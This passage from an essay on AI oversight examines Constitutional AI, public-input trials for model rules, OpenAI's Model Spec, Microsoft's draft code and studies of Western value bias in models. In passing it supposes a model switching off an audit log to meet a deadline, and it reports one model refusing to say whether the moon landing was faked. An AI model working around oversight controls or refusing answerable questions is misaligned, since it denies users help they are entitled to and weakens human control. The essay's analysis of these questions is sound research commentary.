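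Training can also help if it includes the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw errors during training became better at spotting them later. Such training matters more as models improve, because an officer who hasn't seen an incorrect flag for months has less reason to keep checking.

Another approach gives people fewer cases to decide. In conformal prediction, a model proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. According to Sterz and colleagues, this makes people and systems together more accurate on certain tasks. But the guarantee is usually an average over all cases. For example, if four-fifths of taxpayers are employees and the rest are self-employed, the sets could contain the correct answer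 for 97% of employees but only 87% of the self-employed and still meet the 95% target. The "correct" answers may also come from past officials' decisions. The method then reproduces those officials' prejudices and prevents the person deciding the case from choosing an answer outside the set.

None of these features stops an officer who means to apply his own values. To address this, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend in their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), that organisations give clear guidance on when to override, let overseers justify their overrides, show them data on their own biases and monitor the final outcomes. Sterz and colleagues warn that an officer who has to justify each override in a report may stop overriding the system even when she should. The office could reduce that pressure by also asking for a short reason for a random sample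 of confirmations. It would need to examine confirmations anyway, because the officer who wants immigrants investigated only has to agree with the model.

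## Trials of public input into the rules AI is checked against

An AI overseer could read every flag that the tax officers confirm, including those confirmed by the officer who wants immigrants investigated, but it would object to his confirmations only if a rule covered what he does. Whoever writes the rules therefore decides which values the overseer enforces, and for commercial models that is mostly the developer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a short account of one attempt to change this, concedes that a small number of developers set the values and that the public has little chance to give input.

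### How a sentence becomes a verdict

In rule-based checking, people write principles in ordinary language, and a model then judges whether another model's output complies with a given principle. An organisation can use these judgments to block bad outputs before they reach anyone, or to train the other model to produce fewer of them.

Suppose the tax office's model gives this reason for a flag: "Low declared income, but sends 750 euros a month to relatives in Morocco." Two of the office's lawyers have each drafted a rule to enforce the norm that the office must not select anyone because of their nationality.

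| Draft rule | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back any flag whose reasons mention the taxpayer's nationality | Let it through | The reason names a country, but not the taxpayer's nationality |
| Hold back any flag whose reasons apply mostly to people of foreign origin | Hold it back | Few other people send money to Morocco every month |

The overseer applies both rules correctly, and the lawyers agree about the norm, yet this taxpayer faces an inquiry under one wording but not the other. The second rule protects more people, but it would also prevent a flag on someone who hid income in a foreign bank account, if most people with such accounts came from abroad.

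Anthropic's researchers introduced a training method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a second model chooses the one that better fits a principle from a written list, the "constitution". The developers use these choices to train a third model to score answers, then train the first model to write answers that score well.

A principle that only ranks answers can't work as an ethical constraint. If both answers insult the user, the judge still has to pick one, and the model learns that the milder insult was right. No one checks the model's later answers against the principles unless the company also runs a filter. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that the model's outputs might not always live up to the constitution it was trained on. A tax office that wants its ban on using nationality to hold without exception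 also needs a filter.

### Models that vote on each case

In WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues modelled each participant's priorities instead of using an agreed list of principles. They worked with a service that delivers donated food to organisations that can use it, and its organisers had to balance efficient deliveries against a fair distribution. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's employees took part. For each donation, every participant's model voted on their behalf by ranking the possible recipients, and a Borda count, the method Verdiesen used for her drone options, combined the rankings.

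Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues report that the process improved both the perceived fairness of the procedure and the distribution of food. People who disagreed never had to agree on wording, because every decision reflected their disagreement. This suits a service that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. It would suit an AI overseer less well, since a taxpayer can read and contest a rule but can hardly argue with forty people's combined models. The organisers also kept some influence, because somebody has to choose which facts about a donation the models may consider and how much each group's votes count.

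### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how they used the replies in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), and list their own decisions with unusual candour.

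A survey company recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race, which its tools didn't track. Huang and colleagues also screened out anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. The other 42% may also apply for jobs or loans that a model helps to decide. The team excluded them to improve data quality, not because it judged that they had less at stake.

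Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The team supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them taken directly from principles Anthropic already used. Participants could add their own statements after casting at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The team then moderated the statements, reducing their number to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and unintelligible statements, and rewrote others. It also removed some as irrelevant, including one saying that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that no change to a constitution could enable a chatbot to do that. This was true of a chatbot in 2023, but it no longer holds for an AI agent that can send email. The statement also expressed a view about loyalty to users and to the law that other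 participants might have wanted to vote on.

### Counting the votes by group

Simple majorities would have let a large group outvote a small one on everything, so Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and it found two. The score of a statement *s* is the product, over all groups *g*, of the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees with it:

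GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Take an invented case with 800 people in the first group and 200 in the second.

| | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Statement B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The team's cut-off came to 0.723, so B would enter the constitution and A would not, although more people support A. Like a value dam, the measure lets strong opposition within one group block a popular proposal. It also protects a small group better than the tax office's panel did.

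The score depends heavily on the number of groups. If the software had found three groups instead of two, and 86% of each had agreed with B, the score would have fallen to 0.64 and B would have failed. The software also groups people by how they vote, so members of a group may have little else in common. Disabled participants, for example, would count as a group only if they voted differently from everyone else across many statements. If they disagreed with the majority only on one statement that mattered to them alone, the measure would give them no special protection.

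The team took the highest-scoring public statements until they contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing constitution, which the team called the Standard one. This was meant to keep the training comparable, which is reasonable in an experiment, but it means that the length of a company document, not public opinion, determined the cut-off for public statements.

The team finally merged similar statements and put each into the form the training method needs. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues describe this as minimal rewording. The grammatical change is small, but it turned a standard that participants had voted to apply to every answer into an instruction for the judge to prefer the better of two answers. Under the same template, a statement that AI should never do something becomes an instruction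 to choose the response that does it least.

### What changed in the model

The team trained one model on the Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The Public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behavior to encourage more often than behavior to avoid.

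| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |

The points are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. A gap of 22 means raters would prefer the Standard model's answer in about 53% of comparisons, a barely noticeable difference. The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's concern for accessibility may explain why bias against disabled people fell comparatively more.

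The models also behaved differently when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked. The Public model explained at length why the evidence shows that the landing was real, while the Standard model declined to answer. Their constitutions could explain the difference. The Public principle of being "as unbiased and objective as possible" gives a judge a reason to prefer the explanation. One Standard principle requires the judge to choose the answer that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful", and that judge may prefer the refusal because it can't make the questioner feel foolish.

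The effect was reversed on questions about political opinions. The Public model refused more often, and its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well than the Standard model's, by two to three percentage points for every political group. The public had asked for a model that doesn't take sides, and such a model will resemble the public less. This trial would therefore have counted as a failure if the success of public input were measured by how closely a model's answers match people's opinions.

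The experiment shows that a working model can be trained on rules written by ordinary people. It is weaker evidence that public authorship reduced the bias. The two constitutions differed in topics and phrasing as well as authorship, and developers who wrote about accessibility in the same positive style might have achieved the same reduction. To find out, the team would have needed a third constitution, written by developers to match the public one's topics and phrasing. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The tax office couldn't do the same, since most of its oversight consists of such conflicts.

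### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *sharing the latest model spec*, OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a further round with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

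OpenAI asked each participant to review between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably differ, rank four possible answers to each, and explain the ranking. One of the four answers came from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and the team generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants were not asked to read the Spec. Having them rank specific answers is closer to value sensitive design's advice to ask about values through concrete situations, and it avoids a weakness of the Anthropic trial, in which people could agree on "respectful" while picturing quite different answers. However, the organisers chose every situation, so a participant who worried about something outside the prompts could only mention it in a written explanation.

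OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement between the model's rankings and people's is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have scored 50%, so 80% is well above chance but still means that the model reversed about one pair in five. A more serious problem is that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. If, for example, the same model had agreed with people 76% of the time without the Spec, the Spec would account for only four points of the agreement, and the rest would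 reflect what the model had already learned from preference data. Running the model without the Spec, or with a deliberately altered one, would have separated the Spec's effect from that of the earlier training.

The team tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as a case where participants would have wanted the AI to pick up an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but one researcher can't read explanations from a million people. The company adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle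 or feasibility.

Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI lists this among the limits of the work, along with the worry that people may not accept such a heavily automated process as legitimate. It would have been the easiest fault to fix. For example, a tax office that rewrites taxpayers' complaints as rules for an AI overseer could send the draft rules to the same taxpayers, with three flags the rules would hold back and three they would let through.

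The organisers' choices in the two companies' trials compare as follows.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's public input |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults who knew of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who read English |
| What they could react to | Seed statements and each other's statements, after moderation | Prompts and answers that the team selected |
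| How their views were combined | Agreement multiplied across opinion groups | Rankings and explanations, which a researcher or a model turned into proposals |
| Who settled the result | The researchers, who set the cut-off and edited the text | OpenAI's internal review |

Microsoft has since opened a third route. A company post on the same site as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* presents the September 2026 draft code as the subject of a public consultation. Such consultations are open to people the company would never have thought to sample, and they let respondents address the rules themselves. They also attract people with spare time and strong opinions, so the number of comments for or against a rule is a poor measure of public opinion. The office would do well to read the comments for arguments it has missed and use a sampled panel to measure how many people support each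 rule.

### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

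Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the direct stakeholders fairly precise roles. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Everyone else is covered mainly by the values of care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and harm minimisation, which requires the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. For example, if an officer discusses a taxpayer's return with a GPT model, these values give the taxpayer some protection but no authority to instruct the model.

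The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines and the order of authority unchanged. The Spec remains the only source of "root-level" instructions, which are close to ethical constraints because nobody lower in that order can override them. User-level principles are defaults that users can explicitly override.

Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to any of the five values and that the values often conflict. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already favour the same answer, so the examples help little with hard cases. An AI overseer has the same problem with its rules, because an example of a flag that is unfair, useless and illegal doesn't help it judge one that is useful but slightly unfair.

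The Spec takes a position on one conflict, between serving people's deeper interests and leaving decisions to them. A model may point out that the user might later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision. Under a new section, the model should also support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and report evidence that oversight has failed.

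The update removed much of the Spec's style guidance, including sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Value sensitive design's list of thirteen values leaves out kindness. In both cases, the drafters had to decide whether a trait was a value or only a matter of style, and people who never see the Spec's deleted sections can't dispute that decision.

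### Claude's constitution and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The company says the document sets out its vision for Claude's values and behaviour, thoroughly explains the reasons behind it, and is a crucial part of training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Explanations should help a model in situations the authors didn't foresee. They are harder to check answers against, because two careful judges may disagree about whether an answer showed good character but would rarely disagree about whether it disclosed a home address.

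The constitution also raises the question of whether an AI system can itself be a stakeholder. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic says that it wrote the text with Claude as its primary audience and is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. If Claude is one, its designers should count it among those affected. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, thinks it is a dangerous mistake to treat Claude as a possible moral patient. He holds that AIs feel nothing and that a model trained to believe it may have rights would be much harder to control, and he calls for collective norms on how companies draft and use such training documents. His account of Anthropic's motives warrants caution because he runs a competitor, but the norms he calls for would apply equally to his own company.

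Two days before Suleyman's essay, Microsoft released its own draft code of conduct. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it sets behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house MAI models and starts from the idea that people matter more than AI. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) says the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

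Suppose a Microsoft model has to sort 10,000 tax returns by Friday and can finish on time only by switching off a slow audit log. Under the draft, it should miss the deadline however much the office would gain from meeting it, which makes human control a strict constraint. But the rule doesn't specify which humans should have control, so it would also cover a minister who wants opposition donors investigated.

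Value sensitive design requires the people behind such texts to name the stakeholders, give reasons for leaving anyone out, and declare their own values. All three companies partly declare their values, because each presents its text as its own position. Value source analysis would also list a company's commercial aims beside its ethical ones. A company that sells a chatbot has a reason to want fewer refusals, regardless of what is good for its users, and reviewers who know this can check the rules on refusals for signs of that motive. OpenAI identifies stakeholders most clearly, by dividing authority between itself, developers and users. Its 2025 round is also the best example of disclosing who was left out, since it reported the English-language requirement and conceded that this biased the sample. Under value sensitive design, Anthropic and Microsoft would give a similar account of whom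 they consulted on their current texts and why they consulted no one else.

### Rules that users can't see

A company that deploys a model usually supplements the published texts that govern it with a system prompt, standing instructions that take precedence over what the user types. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) analysed official and leaked system prompts to find out what they cover, then surveyed 109 users about what should guide them, drawing on value sensitive design's thirteen values. Users gave particular priority to privacy and freedom from bias. They overwhelmingly wanted to know what the prompts contain, and the kind of control they wanted depended on the aspect of the system's behaviour.

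Survey respondents give up nothing by saying yes to transparency, and 109 people can't speak for everyone who uses a chatbot. The stronger part of the argument is that prompts are easy to change, since nobody has to retrain the model. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI rewrote the instructions for its model Grok several times within one week in July 2025, adding and deleting lines about political incorrectness. A tax office could spend a year agreeing on its overseer's rules with taxpayers, and a manager could undo them in an afternoon by adding the sentence "When in doubt, let the flag through." The office should therefore log every edit to the prompt and have someone outside the audit department approve it, as it would for a change to the threshold.

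In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can settle the rules in advance. They asked 12 researchers who use language models in their work to keep a two-week diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours, the participants worked out which values had been at risk, such as research integrity, and designed ways to act on those values, including maps and sliders. They had mostly experienced misalignment as an unexpected answer or a breakdown in the task or conversation, and seldom as a breach of an ethical principle. Some wanted the option of not using the model at all.

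The diaries are a good way to elicit values, and officers could keep them for their AI overseer. However, the team recruited from its own academic networks, and the recruits were choosing how a tool should serve them. An overseer exists partly to restrain its user. If each officer could move a slider to make the overseer more lenient towards flags on immigrants, the office would give prejudiced officers the discretion it wanted to remove. Letting users adjust the system makes much more sense for defaults than for constraints that protect other people.

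### Who may refuse the result

The companies have reasons for not binding themselves to what the public says. OpenAI argues that participants judged answers one at a time and so couldn't see risks that appear only at scale. A person who approves one tailored political message may not have thought about what happens when a campaign orders a million of them. OpenAI's reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends, and they considered existing safety policy and practical limits. Huang and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public, because they didn't want to invoke a democratic mandate that a survey of 1,002 people can't confer.

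There is also a moral reason for some power to reject the public's choices, since a majority can favor rules that harm outsiders even on a well-designed platform.

None of this shows that the company should be the one to refuse. It has an interest in the outcome, and participants have nobody to appeal to. Publishing the rules does help, and OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help to improve. But the company still decides whether to change a rule that critics object to. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. Caution about the most important rules is understandable, but it means that public input has the most influence on defaults, many of which users can already change themselves, and the least on rules that nobody outside the company can override.

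A company could keep its veto and still give participants more than a chance to make suggestions. Before inviting proposals, it could publish the rules it will not change and explain why. It could then promise a written answer to every proposal that passes a stated threshold, with reasons for any refusal, and let an outside body decide whether the answer addresses the proposal.

The tax office decides whether to accept its own panel's rules, but it also buys a model whose root-level rules neither the office nor the panel can change. Taxpayers may want the overseer to quote a flagged return in full to the person it concerns. If the developer's privacy rules forbid the model to repeat such data, those rules take precedence, though no taxpayer in the town was consulted on them.

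## Surveys and document counts on which ethical traditions dominate

Neither the taxpayers nor most other people had a say in the root-level rules of the model that the tax office bought. If the people who write such rules mostly share one moral outlook, which critics usually call Western, AI overseers may enforce it on everybody. Researchers have tested parts of this concern by counting ethics guidelines, surveying people, and giving models the questionnaires that people answer. Nearly all these studies sort their material by country or language, which are poor proxies for ethical tradition. A guideline from Berlin might be Kantian, utilitarian, or adapted from one written in Washington.

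### Counting guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Twenty came from the United States, 19 from the European Union and its member states, 14 from the United Kingdom and four from Japan. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Private companies had issued 22.6% of the documents and government agencies 21.4%, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

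No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in six. The team included only documents in languages it could read, so the count may understate work in Chinese or Arabic. In a review of 200 guidelines and policies published in 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues found 17 recurring principles. About two-thirds of their documents came from North America and Western Europe.

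*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), the newest large count, covers only governments. It assessed 376 government frameworks in 135 countries, using data up to September 2025. Since the first edition, the average number of index topics that a country's frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The South grew much faster in percentage terms, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. When a Southern framework covers a topic, the coverage is non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the North.

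These three counts don't form a trend, because company principles and national laws are different things. The index also can't show which traditions are becoming more influential, because it scores every country against a human rights standard informed by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. A government that built its policy around social harmony would get credit only where that policy covered the index's topics.

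### Whom the founders of value sensitive design cite

Friedman and colleagues illustrate moral theory with three families: deontology (theories of duty), consequentialism and virtue ethics. Their sources on deontology are Immanuel Kant and three Americans, Ronald Dworkin, Alan Gewirth and John Rawls. Their sources on consequentialism are J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams's debate over utilitarianism and an analysis by Samuel Scheffler. Their sources on virtue ethics are Philippa Foot, Alasdair MacIntyre, and the psychologists Robert Campbell and John Christopher. All of these writers worked in Europe, North America or Australia.

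The omission is most striking under virtue, because Confucian and Buddhist thinkers have written about good character for more than two thousand years. Even European virtue ethics had little visible effect on the method, since the founders don't credit it with any of the thirteen values on their list. Still, a reading list is modest evidence, because it only shows where three academics looked for theory, and a designer in Nairobi can use their interview questions without having read any of the works on it.

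### Asking people in many countries

The largest survey of people's views on machine ethics is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

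Most people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The team then compared the strength of nine preferences across 130 countries and grouped similar countries into three clusters, which it called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was much weaker in the Eastern cluster.

That cluster contained Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Confucian and Islamic ethics have different sources and concepts, so we can't learn much about either from a shared cluster. The participants were also volunteers with internet access, many of them young, male and college-educated, and the site forced them to choose. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray replied in *Nature* in 2020 that when people may also choose to treat everyone equally, most do. A designer who relied on the original results might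 program a car to treat people differently by age when few people wanted that.

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, comes closer to how people use AI. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about their values, then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers as they went. The models' rankings depended partly on where the raters lived, so, as with the tax office's panel, the result can depend on whom the organisers recruit.

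PRISM's conversations were in English, and only its samples for Britain and the United States were nationally representative. The dataset is good evidence that people disagree about what makes a good answer, but these limits make it much weaker evidence of what people in, say, Kenya want. It records each person's ratings separately, so, as Peter and Devlin point out, developers could use it to suit different people instead of seeking one consensus.

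### Comparing models with the World Values Survey

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT the questions of the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Using survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries, they calculated how closely the model's answers followed each country's averages. They then checked whether this similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased.

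The model's similarity to a country's respondents fell as cultural distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had distance data. Squaring that figure suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from it. Atari and colleagues describe the bias as WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

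The model also resembled WEIRD people on a test of thinking style. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, some people pair hair with beard because both are kinds of hair, while others pair hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. The model paired words by category, as the first group does, about as often as people in the Netherlands and Finland. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research that likewise placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

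Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a model moral questions in several languages and found that its answers still fitted WEIRD countries best. The answers varied with the language, but not in a way that reproduced the moral differences between countries. A tax office in Jordan therefore couldn't make its AI overseer reflect local values just by writing the rules in Arabic.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on ten broad values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. They sent each model 150,000 queries because a model's answers vary between runs. The models did not resemble any country, and most were farther from even their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries are from each other (0.484 on the study's measure). The models also formed a tight group, although they came from both American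 and Chinese companies.

Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the earlier ones. Suppose a model is 0.6 from the United States and 0.9 from Pakistan. It is closer to the United States, but still farther from it than any two nations are from each other. "Western" may therefore be a fair description of the direction in which models lean, even if it describes the models themselves poorly. Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was an outlier among human populations, though commentators tend to quote only their finding about WEIRD countries.

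### How one score works

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. For questions with ordered answers, they spaced the options evenly from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between people's answers and the model's single answer.

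Here is an invented example, in which people in one country say how important religion is in their lives.

| Answer | Position | Share of people | Distance if the model answers "not very" | Distance if it answers "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 0 | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rather important | 0.33 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Not very important | 0.67 | 10% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Not at all important | 1 | 5% | 0.33 | 1 |
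| Average, weighted by share | | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Suppose the model first answers "not very important", which gives a gap of 0.50. The researchers then ask it to predict what a person from this country would say, and it answers "very important". The gap shrinks to 0.20, so the score for this prompt is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. A negative score would mean that the prompt had moved the model's answer further from those of the country's people.

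No single answer can bring this gap below 0.20, because the people disagree with each other. Part of any reported gap between a model and a country is therefore unavoidable, and that part is larger for countries whose people are more divided.

With GPT-5.4, the average gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when the prompt asked for a prediction about a person from the country. Telling the model that its user came from there reduced the gap only to 0.336. The model evidently contained more information about other countries' opinions than its default answers reflected. Its predictions may still be stereotypes, and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' depictions of different countries cluster near a global average.

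A small gap isn't always desirable either, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on when it is. If most people in a country wanted the tax office to favour men, a model whose outputs matched that preference would score well.

### Why forced choices mislead

Some studies make a model choose between two options, which can produce a preference it wouldn't otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked the countries. When a neutral midpoint was added, it chose that midpoint in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored the same.

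The layout of a question also affects models' answers. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text, the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Researchers who use only one layout could mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

The order of options also affects *GYROval*, one of the newest tests. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. Models made the secular or independent choice 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting a score without knowing the mix of roles and topics behind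 it.

In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the secular or independent choice, that choice was listed second. A model that always picked the second option would score 91% on those scenarios regardless of what the options said. This pattern would also keep the ranking stable, so the stability doesn't prove that the test measures values. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to rerun part of the test with the order reversed. They also have no human answers to the same scenarios, so their scores can't show which country a model resembles.

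Even a well-designed questionnaire might not predict how a model behaves in use. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which values they would encourage in a given situation, then had them advise a person in that situation. GPT-4o's advice matched its stated values at about 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.30 for random labels. Having the model reason first made the match slightly worse. The tax office would therefore learn more about its overseer by reading fifty flags it had raised in real cases than by giving it the whole World Values Survey.

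### How one tradition could come to dominate

Suppose the office's overseer holds back flags that invade a taxpayer's privacy but ignores how an inquiry affects her family. This rule would be individualist, and it could have reached the overseer in six steps without anyone at the office choosing it. The evidence for some of these steps is much stronger than for others.

Document counts, at least up to 2023, are good evidence that people in a few rich countries write most of the guidelines, but they don't show that developers follow them. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested this by giving software developers and students ethical decisions to make, with or without a professional code of ethics in front of them. The code made no observable difference to their decisions. Guidelines probably have more effect when they become law or training material than when an engineer reads them.

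The guidelines borrow heavily from biomedical ethics, and this second step is the best documented because the texts acknowledge it. The cookie team took its criteria for informed consent partly from the Belmont Report, which an American commission wrote to protect people in medical and behavioural research. In 2018 AI4People, a European group led by Luciano Floridi, took four principles from bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability. Medical ethics has good reason to focus on the individual patient, who bears the risk of treatment. It is plausible that this focus led AI guidelines to neglect families and communities, but nobody has tested this interpretation.

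Third, the laws of large markets affect products sold elsewhere. A company that must meet European rules may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Adams and colleagues report that the EU AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition. The Act adds to many countries' totals because it applies in 27 member states, so this figure doesn't show that it has changed products sold in Ghana. Nobody could have observed such an effect on human oversight, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet.

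The fourth step concerns the text models learn from. English is heavily over-represented in language technology, and people who are offline or can't read contribute little to the internet. Atari and colleagues think training data are the most likely cause of the WEIRD bias, but they didn't test this. A proper test would train two models that differed only in the languages of their data. Until someone does that at scale, the explanation remains a reasonable conjecture, and it doesn't easily explain models whose answers fall outside the range of every country.

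Fifth, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce more like the highly rated ones. The evidence here is better. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models trained on human feedback lean towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. It is less clear whose values the ratings express. Peter and Devlin cite research showing that labellers often put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views, since their pay may depend on it, so hiring labellers in Manila instead of San Francisco might change very little. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their early model reflected both the labellers' preferences and their own.

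If 75 labellers come from one culture and 25 from another, and the two groups disagree completely on 20 questions, a scoring model may record the 75–25 split accurately. But if developers then train the chatbot to give the higher-scoring answer, it will give the larger group's answer to all 20 questions, rather than the proportional 15. Developers can avoid this, for instance by requiring agreement within each group, as Anthropic's public trial did, but they still decide what to do with the result. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one principle from that trial in its later models.

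Nobody has followed a single value through all six steps. To do so, researchers would have to find a rule in an overseer, trace it back to a guideline or a set of ratings, and show that the rule would have been different if other people had written the guideline or done the rating. So far, the case for dominance consists of separate pieces of evidence linked mostly by inference.

### What other traditions propose

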